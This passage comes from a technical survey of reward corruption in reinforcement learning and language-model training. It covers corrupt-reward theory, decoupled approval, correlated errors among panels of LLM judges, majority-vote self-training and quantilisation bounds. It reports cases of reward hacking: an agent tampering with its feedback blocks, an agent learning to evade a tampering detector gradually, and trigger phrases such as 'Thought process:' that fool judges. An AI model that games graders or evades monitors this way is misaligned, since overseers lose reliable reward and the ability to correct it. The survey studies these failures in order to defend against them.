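They then analysed two Bayesian learners, which start with a probability for each possible world and update it as they observe rewards. One maximises the observed reward it expects. The other treats observed rewards only as evidence and maximises the true reward it expects, so it would avoid a high-scoring state that it believed to be corrupt. Even with only two corrupt states, both can have a long-run regret per step of

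1 − 1/n

where n is the number of risky states.

Suppose there are ten risky states, with observed rewards of 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1.0. After exploring them all, the learner settles on one, say the state that scores 1.0. The same scores could come from a world in which the true rewards of the top and bottom states are swapped. This world meets every assumption, because only two states are corrupt and good states are as common as before. The learner settles on the same state there and receives a true reward of 0.1 per step forever, when it could have received 1.0. With 100 states, the regret would be 0.99 per step, although only 2% of the states are corrupt. The same construction works against a learner whose beliefs lead it to a different state.

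This is a worst-case result, and Bayesian learners are not designed for the worst case. Bayes' rule changes the relative probability of two worlds only if they predict the data differently, and the ordinary and swapped worlds predict exactly the same scores. A learner that initially treats the ordinary world as a million times more likely than the swapped one will keep that ratio however many scores it sees. It will do well on average if its initial probabilities are accurate, but the scores can't be used to check whether they are.

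A developer might reply that two errors among 100 outputs are unlikely to include the one the learner chooses. But training selects outputs for their high scores, which concentrates false positives. If 1% of outputs are correct, and the grader accepts all of them along with 1% of the wrong ones, about half of the accepted outputs are wrong. Everitt and colleagues make a similar point about the boat race and the shower, where the corrupt states are exactly the ones the learner prefers. (They show that choosing at random among high-scoring states limits the damage.)

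### Feedback about one state from another

The two Bayesian learners fail because they observe a state's reward only while they are in that state, so nothing they observe elsewhere can reveal that a corrupt state's observed reward is inflated. Everitt and colleagues therefore define decoupled feedback, in which a learner in state s receives a report R̂ₛ(s′) on the reward of a randomly drawn state s′, or a blank if s provides no information about s′.

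The premise about errors changes too. Whether a report is wrong must depend on where the learner is when it receives it, and not on which state the report is about. In a safe state every report is correct, and at most q of the other states ever produce a wrong one. The learner can then discover the true reward of every state if, for each state s′, it can get reports

- from at least one safe state, or
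- from more than 2q states.

With 2q + 1 reports, at most q are wrong, so the majority is right. Everitt and colleagues prove that the learner finds all the true rewards in a finite expected time and that the second Bayesian learner's regret per step then goes to zero. The bound on that time is large because the proof assumes the learner moves at random. With 100 states, ten actions and at most two expected steps between any two states, the bound is 80 billion steps.

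Their smallest example has two states with rewards of 0 or 1, at most one of which is corrupt:

| Feedback | Reports received in state 1 | Reports received in state 2 | True rewards still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | State 1 is worth 0 | State 2 is worth 1 | (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) |
| Decoupled | State 1 is worth 0, state 2 is worth 1 | State 1 is worth 0, state 2 is worth 1 | (0, 1) |

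With decoupled feedback, any other answer would require both states to be corrupt. In ordinary reinforcement learning, each state's only observer is itself, so the number of observers exceeds 2q only if q is zero.

Everitt and colleagues argue that occasional careful evaluations by a person could meet the condition, if they are done in a laboratory where the learner's sensors are known to work. Learning by watching a supervisor act is a borderline case, because the supervisor's actions mostly give information about nearby states. In one of their examples, the learner misperceives the supervisor in a single state, concludes that the supervisor likes that state, and stays in it forever.

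### When an automated grader meets the condition

An ordinary grader's verdict depends only on the question and the output. If it wrongly accepts answers containing "python", it will accept them in any other session and on any other machine. Reports from different sessions and machines will then all contain the same error, so a majority vote cannot correct it. Decoupling therefore doesn't help when the grader misjudges the output itself. Everitt and colleagues note this limit and say that mistaken evaluations probably need different assumptions from faulty sensors.

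The condition can hold if the learner interferes with the grading process. Suppose an agent edits the test files on the machine where it works. The error is limited to that session, so a developer can run the saved program against a clean copy of the tests and get the right verdict. Text in an output that misleads a language-model judge is different, because it is still there whenever the output is graded again.

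Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, turned the idea into a training rule. At each step, the program draws two actions independently from the policy. The agent carries out one of them, and a supervisor gives an approval score for the other, which is the only one that the update makes more or less likely. Suppose that tampering adds an amount c to whatever score comes back, and that c depends on the action carried out but not on the action under evaluation. The expected update then contains an extra term:

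(average of c) × (average of ∇ log π(k))

Here k is the action being evaluated and π(k) is its probability. The second average is zero for every policy because probabilities add up to one, so tampering does not change the average update. If the two actions were the same, as in ordinary training, an action that tampered would be credited with the bonus it produced.

The rule was tested in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The distance between two blocks records the feedback, so the agent can change the recorded feedback by pushing them.

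| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action carried out | 18% | 13.4 |
| Approval of an independently drawn action | 6% | 13.7 |
| True rewards that the agent can't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from using approval, which already reflects an action's later consequences, so the agent has no reason to set up future chances to tamper. Decoupling reduced tampering to the rate of an agent that gains nothing by tampering. The detector had caught every case of tampering by a separate agent, but the agent trained against the detector learned to evade it by moving the blocks a little at a time.

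The experiment does not test misjudgment, because the approval scores came from a network trained on the true rewards. Uesato and colleagues also say that their condition is too strong for many real settings. It fails if there are "self-aggrandizing actions", which raise the score specifically when the supervisor evaluates those same actions, as a keyword that fools a grader does.

Separate graders could also act as the different observers. A majority of 2q + 1 graders is right if at most q of them are wrong about any one output, but graders that share mistakes may not meet this condition.

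### Knowledge about where errors lie

Other assumptions restrict the pattern of errors instead of the source of feedback. In *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes*, Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues (2019) assume that the learner knows a distance between states, and that the true rewards of two states never differ by more than the distance between them. They also assume that corrupt states violate this limit more than any uncorrupted state does. Their algorithm ranks states by how badly they violate the limit and removes the worst until no violations remain, which provably finds every corrupt state.

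In a small grid where two corner squares showed a reward of 11 instead of 6, an ordinary learner went to one of those corners and earned a true reward of 48. The learner with the algorithm earned 64, as much as a learner that saw the true rewards, but it needed 57,000 episodes instead of about 31,000.

This shows that scores can be enough if the learner knows something about how true rewards are arranged. But most graded tasks have no obvious right measure of distance between outputs. The answers 79.637 and 81.637 differ in only two digits, but only one is correct. Exploitable errors also may not appear as isolated spikes in the score, since a grader that accepts every output containing "python" gives all of those outputs the same score.

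Arithmetic can be used to find some errors in answer checkers. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) describes an audit that rewrites reference answers and runs the checker on the results. If the checker rejects a rewritten answer that keeps the original meaning, that is certainly a false negative, and if it accepts one that changes the meaning, that is certainly a false positive. The audit needs no human labels or stronger model. Egashira and colleagues call for ways to diagnose systematic errors without full access to the true reward, and this audit partly meets that need. But it tests only how the checker matches answers, so it can't find a wrong reference answer. Gupta and Joshi point out that answer checkers and programs that run tests all depend on a trusted key or test.

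Gaikwad (2025) claims in the working paper *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment* that knowing which questions the feedback is biased on is enough. The paper considers two possible worlds that differ in which of two answers to those questions is better. The feedback favours the better answer with probability ½ + ε in one world and ½ − ε in the other. To find out which world is real, Gaikwad proposes collecting feedback on those questions and taking a majority vote.

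The argument doesn't work as stated, because the two worlds produce identical feedback. Suppose answer A is better in the first world and answer B in the second. In the first world, the feedback favours A with probability ½ + ε. In the second, it favours B with probability ½ − ε, and therefore A with probability ½ + ε again. No number of queries can tell the two worlds apart. The vote would have to count how often the feedback favours the truly better answer, but the learner doesn't know which answer that is. A single trusted label on a flagged question would show which world is the true one, since there are only two possibilities.

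### Missing scores and correct scores

Recent work on "monitored" decision problems studies learners that sometimes receive no reward signal. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) calls a problem solvable if some policy is optimal for every reward function that fits what the learner can observe, and hopeless if every policy is optimal for at least one such reward function. Everitt and colleagues' unrestricted setting is hopeless in this sense, because a constant true reward fits any set of scores and makes every policy optimal.

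According to *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025), a single reward that the learner can never observe is enough to remove the guarantee of finding an optimal policy. The paper therefore aims for the policy that does best in the worst case consistent with the observations. This approach suits missing scores better than wrong ones, because the learner knows which scores are missing and can assume the worst about them. If a grader could recognise the outputs it can't judge and leave them unscored, some of its errors would become missing scores, which are easier to handle.

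In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) strengthen the negative results by considering an agent that, unlike Everitt's learner, knows the truth. They ask whether training will make the agent report it when an evaluator rewards answers that match the evaluator's own best guess.

A mistake is learnable if, given what the agent can see, the evaluator's most likely verdict differs from the most likely truth. If training includes any such mistakes, every agent that earns the maximum reward gives the evaluator's answer instead of its own. This follows directly, because agents earn reward by agreeing with the evaluator. Real training may stop well before this optimum, as it did with models that never discovered a grader's trigger.

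Random errors are harmless here as long as each verdict is more likely right than wrong. This condition is stricter than requiring a positive J. For example, an evaluator that labels 95% of correct programs and 60% of faulty programs as correct has a J of 0.35, but an agent that recognises a faulty program does best by calling it correct.

The other theorem applies even if the grader makes no mistakes during training. Suppose an engineer correctly labels a set of programs as working or faulty, but would miss subtle faults in harder programs. An agent that reports whether the code works and an agent that predicts the engineer's label get identical scores throughout training and differ only on the harder programs. If the training method selects agents only by their training scores, it may produce either one.

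The theorem shows that this failure is possible but doesn't estimate how likely it is. It also doesn't cover training methods that favour one kind of agent for some other reason, such as evidence from inside the model about what it believes.

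## Panels of graders that share errors

A grader's own scores can't reveal its systematic errors, so an obvious remedy is to add other graders and take a vote. How much this helps depends on how often the graders make the same mistakes.

### The jury theorem

The classic argument for voting is the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It has two premises:

- Each grader is more likely to be right than wrong.
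- The graders' errors are independent given the truth, so one grader's mistake on an output doesn't make another's more likely.

If both hold, the majority's accuracy rises toward 100% as the panel grows. For example, suppose each grader is 80% accurate. The majority of a panel of three is right when all three graders are right (51.2% of the time) or exactly two are (38.4%), for a total of 89.6%. The majority of a panel of nine is right 98.0% of the time.

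The first premise has to hold for correct and wrong outputs separately. If each grader accepts 95% of correct outputs but also 60% of wrong ones, like the evaluator described earlier, a majority of nine independent graders accepts 73% of wrong outputs. A developer who knows these rates can solve the problem by requiring at least eight of the nine graders to accept an output. The panel would then accept 93% of correct outputs and only 7% of wrong ones.

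Failures of the second premise are harder to repair. Suppose every grader misjudges the same 10% of outputs, perhaps because they all treat a confident tone as a sign of correctness. Each grader is still 80% accurate overall, and the graders' errors on the other outputs are independent. The table compares this panel with a fully independent one and with a third panel, in which every grader is always right on the same half of the outputs and has a 60% chance of being right on each of the others.

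| Number of graders | Independent errors | 10% of outputs fool everyone | Shared difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 90% | 87% | 82% |
| 9 | 98% | 90% | 87% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 90% | 100% |

When 10% of outputs fool every grader, no panel can exceed 90% accuracy. If the graders instead only find the same outputs difficult, a large enough panel still grades everything correctly, but it needs many more members.

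As a panel grows, the share of votes for the right verdict on an output approaches the average grader's probability of judging that output correctly. A very large panel that decides by majority vote is therefore right about exactly those outputs where this probability is above one half. An average above one half across all outputs does not ensure that the panel is right about each one.

The 10% figure also describes a fixed set of outputs. If a policy can learn to fool the whole panel, it can exploit the panel as it would a single grader.

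### Asking the same grader again

An easy way to get more votes is to run one grader several times. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, divide a language-model judge's error on an answer into a systematic part, its average error over many runs, and a fluctuation from run to run. Averaging over independent runs shrinks the fluctuation but leaves the systematic part unchanged.

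Taking a majority vote over repeated runs can make errors more likely. If a judge has a 60% chance of accepting a particular wrong output each time, the majority accepts it 73% of the time with nine runs and 98% with 101 runs.

Scores varied little between runs in Feng and colleagues' data, so repeated grading could have removed little of the error. They tested three judges that compared answers to factual questions with lists of accepted answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, the scores from two runs of the same judge differed by about 0.02 on average, while the judges' average error was about 0.11. Incomplete lists caused many of the errors. The development tests included 26 correct answers that the dataset's labels counted as wrong. Judges that saw only the lists gave these answers average scores of about 0.3, while judges that also received facts retrieved for the question gave them average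 scores between 0.65 and 0.78. The retrieved facts corrected part of a systematic error that repeated grading would not have corrected.

### Nine judges and their effective votes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested whether models from different companies make different mistakes, using nine judges from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two Llama 4 models. In the main test, the judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The test used 1,000 sentence pairs from the MNLI dataset, each labeled by 100 people, and Kohli took the most common human label as correct.

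For each pair of judges, Kohli calculated φ, the correlation between their errors. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the two judges err on exactly the same items. The average over all pairs was 0.391.

This figure can be converted into a number of effective votes. If each judge's error has variance v and every pair has correlation φ, the average error of k judges has variance v(1 + (k − 1)φ)/k. The average of n independent judges would have variance v/n. Setting these equal gives

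**effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)**

For nine judges, the formula gives 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 effective votes, compared with 1.96 for five judges. As k increases, the formula approaches 1/φ, so adding more judges with the same correlation could never yield more than about 2.6 effective votes.

The panel labeled 72.0% of the items correctly, and the best single judge labeled 71.8% correctly. Kohli then simulated judges with the same error rates, including higher rates on items that people disagreed about, but made their errors independent. The simulated panel was 94.0% accurate. The nine real judges all chose the same label for 319 items, and 29 of those labels (9.1%) were wrong. If their errors had been independent, about 0.02% of unanimous labels would have been wrong.

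Ambiguous items could explain some of the correlation, but they don't seem to be the main cause. Of the 51 items that all nine judges got wrong, 36 were in the third of the dataset where people disagreed most. But when Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among items with similar levels of human disagreement, the average correlation fell to 0.060. And on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes. However, human disagreement is an imperfect measure of what models find difficult, so shared difficulty could explain more than these tests suggest.

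Choosing judges from different companies helped very little. The correlation between two models was about 0.44 if they came from the same company and averaged 0.39 if they came from different ones. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. A panel with only the best judge from each family had 1.93 effective votes. Rewording the prompt made almost no difference, and asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.456.

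Kohli estimates that panels of people would have between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes on this dataset and two similar ones, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the models. The estimate comes from drawing ten human labels at random for each item. However, the comparison favours people, because the human majority defined the correct answers, so a mistake shared by most people would count as correct.

The number of effective votes also doesn't determine how accurate a majority will be. In the earlier table, the panel with a shared 10% blind spot has φ = 0.44, which gives nine graders 2.0 effective votes. The panel with shared difficulties has φ = 0.25, which gives them 3.0. The first panel is still more accurate with nine graders (90% against 87%), although the second is more accurate with unlimited graders. A limit of 2.6 effective votes is therefore not a limit on accuracy. Kohli's panel barely beat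 its best member on MNLI and did worse than its best member on the three other tasks, which is more direct evidence against panels.

### Better ways to combine the votes

A majority vote ignores differences between judges, so a better rule might recover some of the lost accuracy. Kohli tried three alternatives. The first, the Dawid–Skene method (1979), estimates the judges' error rates and the true labels together, using only the votes. The second weights each judge by its accuracy on labelled items. The third uses labelled items to find weights that reduce shared errors. The table shows accuracy on four tasks. SNLI is like MNLI, AlphaNLI asks which of two explanations is more plausible, and RewardBench asks which of two responses is better.

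| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Dawid–Skene | 70.7% | 77.6% | 89.5% | 92.7% |
| Weighted by accuracy | 72.2% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Weighted to reduce shared errors | 72.4% | 78.4% | 86.2% | 94.1% |
| Best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Simulated independent judges | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

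The Dawid–Skene method and accuracy weighting recovered at most 11% of the gap between majority voting and independent judges. Weighting to reduce shared errors recovered 21% on RewardBench but made the panel worse on AlphaNLI.

Kohli concludes that no weighting scheme could extract a third independent vote from such a panel. The table doesn't support such a broad conclusion about accuracy. Giving the best judge all the weight is also a weighting scheme, and on SNLI it would recover 46% of the gap. Finding the best judge requires labelled items, but so did two of the schemes that Kohli tested.

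There is also a theoretical reason to think better rules exist. Suppose two judges are exact copies, each 70% accurate, and a third judge is independent and 80% accurate. A method that assumes all three are independent counts the copies' agreement as two pieces of evidence, so it always follows them and is right 70% of the time. If the method recognised the copies and counted them once, it would follow the third judge and be right 80% of the time.

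*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) gives an example with a larger error. Three judges vote on whether a label is 0 or 1. Two of them tend to agree with each other, and the third tends to differ from both. For one pattern of votes, a method that uses every judge's correct error rates but assumes the judges are independent gives label 1 a probability of 0.968. The correct probability is 0.038, because this pattern of agreement almost never occurs when the label is 1.

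The example is somewhat artificial, because two of its judges are usually wrong and the pattern occurs on only about one item in 400. Over all patterns, the probabilities in the paper imply that assuming independence raises the error rate from 13.8% to 16.2%.

Balasubramanian and colleagues' theorems show that the loss can be much larger, and that it need not shrink as the panel grows. In the simplest case, every judge votes yes half the time, whatever the truth. When the true answer is yes, most judges vote the same way, but their shared vote is as likely to be no as yes. When the true answer is no, the judges split about evenly. A method that assumes independence gets no information from the votes, because each vote on its own is unrelated to the truth. If the method instead accounts for this pattern, it can infer the answer from how one-sided the vote is, and its error rate falls to zero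 as the panel grows.

Their other theorem covers judges that are individually better than chance. Suppose half of all outputs are correct. About 30% of a large panel votes yes on each wrong output. On correct outputs, 90% of the panel votes yes four times out of five, but only 10% does the rest of the time, when a shared error misleads most judges. A method that assumes the judges err independently treats a 10% vote as overwhelming evidence that the output is wrong, so it misjudges a fifth of correct outputs, or 10% of all outputs, however many judges there are. A method that accounts for this pattern accepts these outputs, because wrong ones never get so few yes votes.

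To use the pattern of votes, we need to know how the judges' votes are correlated both when the output is correct and when it is wrong. Six judges form 15 pairs, so we need 30 correlations in addition to the judges' individual error rates. If the correlations are the same in both cases, the best rule is still a weighted vote, but with different weights. If they differ, the best rule also depends on which judges agree with each other.

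Balasubramanian and colleagues estimate these quantities from unlabelled votes by alternating between guessing the labels and updating the correlations. In tests with six judges on three tasks, the method scored higher than a weighted vote that assumed independence, with 90% against 82% in judging whether a passage answers a question, 79% against 72% in detecting toxic comments, and 68% against 61% in finding faulty summaries.

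These methods use only the votes, so they cannot distinguish wrong outputs that every judge accepts from good outputs that every judge accepts. In Kohli's main test, this limit accounts for only a small part of the loss, because at least one judge disagreed with the others on 251 of the panel's 280 mistakes. A better rule could in principle correct some of those 251, although the judges also disagreed on 430 items that the panel got right.

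### Separating quality from what else judges reward

Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, make a more specific assumption about why judges err together. They assume that each score reflects the output's true quality and a few hidden influences, such as length or style, that affect several judges at once. Their method uses the correlations between judges' scores to separate direct links between particular judges from factors that affect many of them. It then identifies one of these factors as quality and uses it to estimate each output's quality.

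The weak point is deciding which factor is quality. The correlations may show that two factors affect the scores, but not which one the developer wants to measure. By default, one version of CARE treats the factor with the strongest shared effect as quality, on the assumption that judges respond more to quality than to anything else. If they responded most to length, the method would measure length. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human-rated examples when the assumption is doubtful.

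They tested CARE on 12 public datasets, with 11 to 20 small models as judges. On the six datasets with numerical scores, it had lower error than every alternative they tried. Its average improvement over majority voting was about 13%, and the largest was 26.8%. On the six datasets with two possible verdicts, the version of CARE designed for such data beat every alternative on five, while the other version did worse than majority voting on three.

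CARE also reduced some exploitable errors. Language-model judges sometimes accept an answer that consists only of a phrase such as "Thought process:". The majority of the panel accepted this phrase 67% of the time, and CARE never did. But four of the six triggers Zhao and colleagues tried still succeeded against CARE between 37% and 50% of the time. They report only false positives for this test, so it is unclear how many correct answers CARE would have accepted at the same settings.

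These results conflict less with Kohli's than they seem to. Zhao and colleagues tested CARE with judges of at most 14 billion parameters and mainly compared it with other ways of combining votes. Kohli used much stronger judges and compared the panel with its best member and with simulated independent judges. A method can beat majority voting and still be far less accurate than a panel of independent judges would be. On one dataset of chatbot comparisons, for example, CARE's better version was right 58% of the time, compared with 52% for majority voting.

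Kohli argues that CARE would face the same limit as the other methods, because judges from the same family are hardly more correlated than judges from different families, but didn't test this. The low correlation would be a problem for a method that grouped judges by family, but CARE infers shared influences from the scores themselves, so whether it would help with Kohli's panel is an open question. Gupta and Joshi point out that neither team tested its methods in reinforcement learning, where a policy could learn to exploit the remaining errors.

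### Errors shared by answers to the same question

GRPO combines several scores even with only one grader, because it compares a group of answers to the same question. Researchers often argue that this makes it robust to noise, since a mistake about one answer should matter less in a larger group. The argument assumes that the grader's errors within a group are independent.

Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, tested this assumption on 24,998 groups of eight answers that a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model gave to mathematical problems. Rule-based checkers' errors on answers to the same question had a correlation of 0.530. By the formula for effective votes, eight answers with this correlation provide only as much information about the checker's errors as 1.70 independent answers.

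The correlation depended on the form of the answer. It was close to zero for answers with units or percent signs, 0.47 for fractions and 0.69 for square roots. One explanation is that a model tends to write the same answer the same way each time, so a checker that can't read one attempt can't read the others.

But Xin acknowledges that the correlation of 0.530 may also reflect the difficulty of the questions. If a checker makes more mistakes on some questions than on others, its errors will be correlated across the whole dataset even if they are independent within each question. Xin also calculated the correlation from the checkers' verdicts and the reference answers, without human labels, and doesn't explain how this separates the checker's mistakes from the model's own, which also tend to occur together on hard questions. The correlation is therefore weak evidence about how independent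 the checker's errors are within each question.

When errors occur together, they can remove the training signal from a group of answers. Suppose four of eight answers are correct, and the checker rejects half of all correct answers. If its errors are independent, it rejects all four one time in 16. If all four use the same notation and the checker rejects that notation half the time, it rejects all four one time in two. When all four are rejected, every answer in the group scores zero and the model learns nothing from that group.

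Shared errors aren't necessarily worse than independent ones. In the programming experiment by Plesner and colleagues, reversing the rewards for a whole group did less damage than reversing them separately. A checker that fails on the same question every time it appears is a greater danger, because further training can't provide the missing signal. Gupta and Joshi list the effect of group size on correlated errors as an open problem.

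Xin argues that adding graders and voting can't solve this problem, because the correlation is between answers, not between graders. That is true if the new graders misjudge answers in the same notation. But in a separate test against human labels, Xin found that exact text matching correctly judged 72.0% of answers with fractions, while a checker that compared numerical values correctly judged 98.7%. Replacing the text matcher with the numerical checker would remove most of these errors, whether or not they are correlated.

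### Using the model's own majority as the grader

Graders share errors most completely when the panel consists of the policy's own answers. *TTRL* (2025) introduced test-time reinforcement learning, in which the model answers each question many times and the most common answer serves as the label in place of a reference answer. Every output that matches the label gets a reward of 1, and all others get 0.

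These rewards can be accurate even when most of the majority answers are wrong. Gupta and Joshi report that at the start of training in one experiment, 92% of the rewards were correct, although only 37% of the majority answers were. When the model is unsure, its wrong answers vary, so most of them differ from the wrong majority answer and correctly get zero reward.

The 92% figure overstates how good the grader is. Suppose the correct answer is 15, and the model's eight answers are 12, 12, 15, 7, 9, 20, 31 and 44. The majority answer is 12, and five of the eight rewards are right. But the three mistakes matter more, because both answers of 12 get a reward and the only correct answer gets none. On this question, J is 0 − 2/7, about −0.29, so training pushes the model away from the correct answer.

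He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, analyse training that rewards a model for matching its own majority answer. Let p be the probability that the model gives the majority answer, and β the strength of the penalty for moving away from the current policy. If training on the current majority answer continued until it reached the best policy under that penalty, the odds p/(1 − p) would be multiplied by e^(1/β). A real update moves the odds only part of the way. He, Zuo and colleagues prove that if the majority answer never changes and each update makes it more likely, p approaches 1.

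For example, a model that answers 12 in 40% of attempts and 15 in 35% would eventually always answer 12, whether or not 12 is correct. If training on one question did not affect the others, final accuracy would equal the share of questions on which the model's most common answer was correct before training. Training would therefore teach the model to give in one attempt the answer it could already have found by voting over many attempts.

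But *TTRL* reports that trained models can do better than this. Gupta and Joshi cite its result that Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 12.9 to 40.2, but they warn that the model may have seen the problems before.

The limit was probably exceeded because training on one question affects others. He and colleagues found some evidence of this in an experiment that rewarded confidence instead of agreement. They trained a small Qwen model separately on six problems for which the answer with the highest reward was usually wrong. The model nevertheless began to solve two other problems it had previously got wrong. However, training on a problem rarely corrected the model's answer to that problem. When they trained on 25 problems one at a time, the model's top answer changed from wrong to right on two and from right to wrong on one.

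One question's effect on another can also be harmful. A model that gave the same answer to every question would always agree with itself and earn full reward, so a model can exploit a reward for agreement. When He and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on about 17,000 problems with majority-vote rewards, it at first improved as much as a model trained on correct answers. Then its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. They varied four training settings across five reward methods based on the model's agreement or confidence, and nearly every run eventually deteriorated. Even with the most stable settings they found, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

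Gupta and Joshi report that the share of correct rewards in one of these runs fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps. The policy being trained was also the grader, so training changed the grader, and the initial accuracy of the rewards did not reliably indicate their later accuracy.

Training can make a model stop solving some problems without lowering its average accuracy. Gupta and Joshi describe a study of three models in which 21.6% of problems were lost during training and only 0.7% were newly learned, although accuracy on a single attempt stayed level or rose. This can happen when a model becomes more consistent on problems it often solves but stops finding rare correct answers to others.

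He and colleagues found that training on small sets of problems avoided collapse, so the method may still help adapt a model to a particular task. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that there has been no formal account of when these labels can be trusted, and proposes considering how reliable the vote is on each question. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises majority voting for discarding information about less common answers, which may include the correct one.

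Such refinements may make better use of the model's answers, but they can't reveal that a popular answer is wrong if the model consistently gives it. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how a popular wrong answer can gain votes with each round of training, and uses checks from outside the model to interrupt this.

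## Limiting how far training moves the model

A panel of graders can't correct a mistake that all its members make. A developer can instead accept that some systematic errors will remain, and limit how much more often the policy triggers them after training. The guarantees for this approach require that errors be rare among the base policy's outputs and that the trained policy stay close to the base policy. The errors don't have to be random or independent.

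### Two bounds on the error rate

Let π₀(y) be the probability that the base policy gives output y, and π(y) the probability after training. Let E be the set of outputs that the grader misjudges, and ε the share of the base policy's outputs that fall in E. The examples below use ε = 0.1%, or one output in a thousand. After training, the share of outputs in E is

π(E) = Σ π₀(y) × [π(y)/π₀(y)], summed over the outputs y in E

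The fraction in brackets is the density ratio, which measures how many times more likely training has made an output. If no density ratio exceeds M, then

**error rate after training ≤ Mε**

For example, if training makes no output more than 10 times as likely, the error rate is at most 1%.

The other bound uses an average instead of a maximum. The χ² (chi-squared) divergence is the average of (π(y)/π₀(y) − 1)² over the base policy's outputs, which makes the average squared density ratio 1 + χ². The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that the average of a product is at most the square root of the product of the average squares. Applying it to the density ratio and a variable that is 1 for outputs in E and 0 elsewhere gives

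**error rate after training ≤ √(ε(1 + χ²))**

With χ² = 9, the bound on the share of errors is 10%. This is close to the best possible bound, because a policy with χ² = 9 can raise that share from 0.1% to 9.6%. Capping every density ratio at 10 also keeps χ² at or below 9, but it lowers the bound to 1%.

Both bounds hold for any pattern of errors, including a keyword that always fools the grader. The developer can estimate ε before training. If the grader makes no errors on about 3,000 randomly chosen outputs of the base policy, the developer can be 95% confident that ε is below 0.1%. This estimate stays valid as the policy changes, because the ε in the bounds is the error rate under the base policy.

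M is harder to know, because the density ratios that matter most may belong to outputs the developer has never sampled. GRPO caps the change from each update but not the total change over many updates. If each update could raise an output's probability by at most 20%, 38 updates could still make it a thousand times more likely.

### Choosing among the base policy's outputs

A developer can control the density ratio exactly by leaving the model unchanged and selecting among its outputs. Quantilisation, which Taylor proposed in 2016, takes the highest-scoring fraction q of the base policy's outputs and samples one in proportion to the base policy's probabilities. Each output in that fraction becomes 1/q times as likely, so the error rate is at most ε/q.

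Best-of-N sampling draws N outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. An output can be selected only if it is drawn, and the chance of drawing it in N attempts is at most N times its original probability. If the original probability of an error is ε, the error rate is therefore at most Nε. In the worst case, errors score higher than all other outputs, so best-of-N selects an error whenever the sample contains one, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − ε)^N.

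| Method | Bound on the error rate | Error rate if only errors get the top score |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 1% | 1% |
| Top 1% | 10% | 10% |
| Best of 100 | 10% | 9.5% |
| Best of 1,000 | 100% | 63% |

Everitt and colleagues prove a similar result for their corrupt-reward model. Their quantilising learner explores every state, picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, and stays there. The theorem assumes the same easy environment as their result on Bayesian learners, in which, for any δ, at most a fraction δ of the states have a true reward below δ. At most k of the n states may be corrupt. With δ = 1 − √(k/n), the long-run regret per step is at most

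1 − (1 − √(k/n))²

If 0.1% of states are corrupt, this is about 0.06. If two out of 100 states are corrupt, it is 0.26, whereas the Bayesian learners in the earlier example could have a regret of 0.99.

A learner's chance of ending up in a corrupt state can depend on whether it randomises over actions or over states. In one of Everitt and colleagues' examples, one action leads to a good state and many others lead to the same corrupt state. A learner that sometimes acts at random nearly always ends up in the corrupt state, but one that chooses at random between the two states ends up there half the time. Similarly, a language model can express one trick in many ways. The bound Mε allows for this because ε includes the probability of every variant.

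Whether heavier selection helps or hurts depends on the grader's behaviour at its very highest scores. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, study rejection sampling, which draws outputs until one scores above a threshold. For a question that the base policy answers correctly with probability R, the accuracy of the selected output is

TPR × R / (TPR × R + FPR × (1 − R))

where TPR and FPR are the grader's true-positive and false-positive rates at that threshold. As the threshold rises, both rates fall. If they approach zero together and their ratio approaches a, accuracy approaches

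aR / (aR + 1 − R)

For R = 20%, this limit is 71% if a is 10, 20% if a is 1, and 0% if only wrong answers get the top scores. If some correct answers score higher than every wrong one, accuracy reaches 100%. Best-of-N has the same limit, though under mild assumptions it is less accurate than rejection sampling for the same average number of samples.

A grader can therefore have a high J at an ordinary threshold and still select badly under strong optimisation. Dorner and colleagues also prove that results with few samples don't determine the limit, because accuracy can rise to 100% or fall to zero after the same early improvement. When they used Qwen and Llama models to grade answers to school mathematics questions, some graders gave similar accuracy at first but different accuracy later, as predicted. The result is relevant to training too, because the best policy under a KL penalty approaches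 the rejection-sampling policy as the penalty goes to zero.

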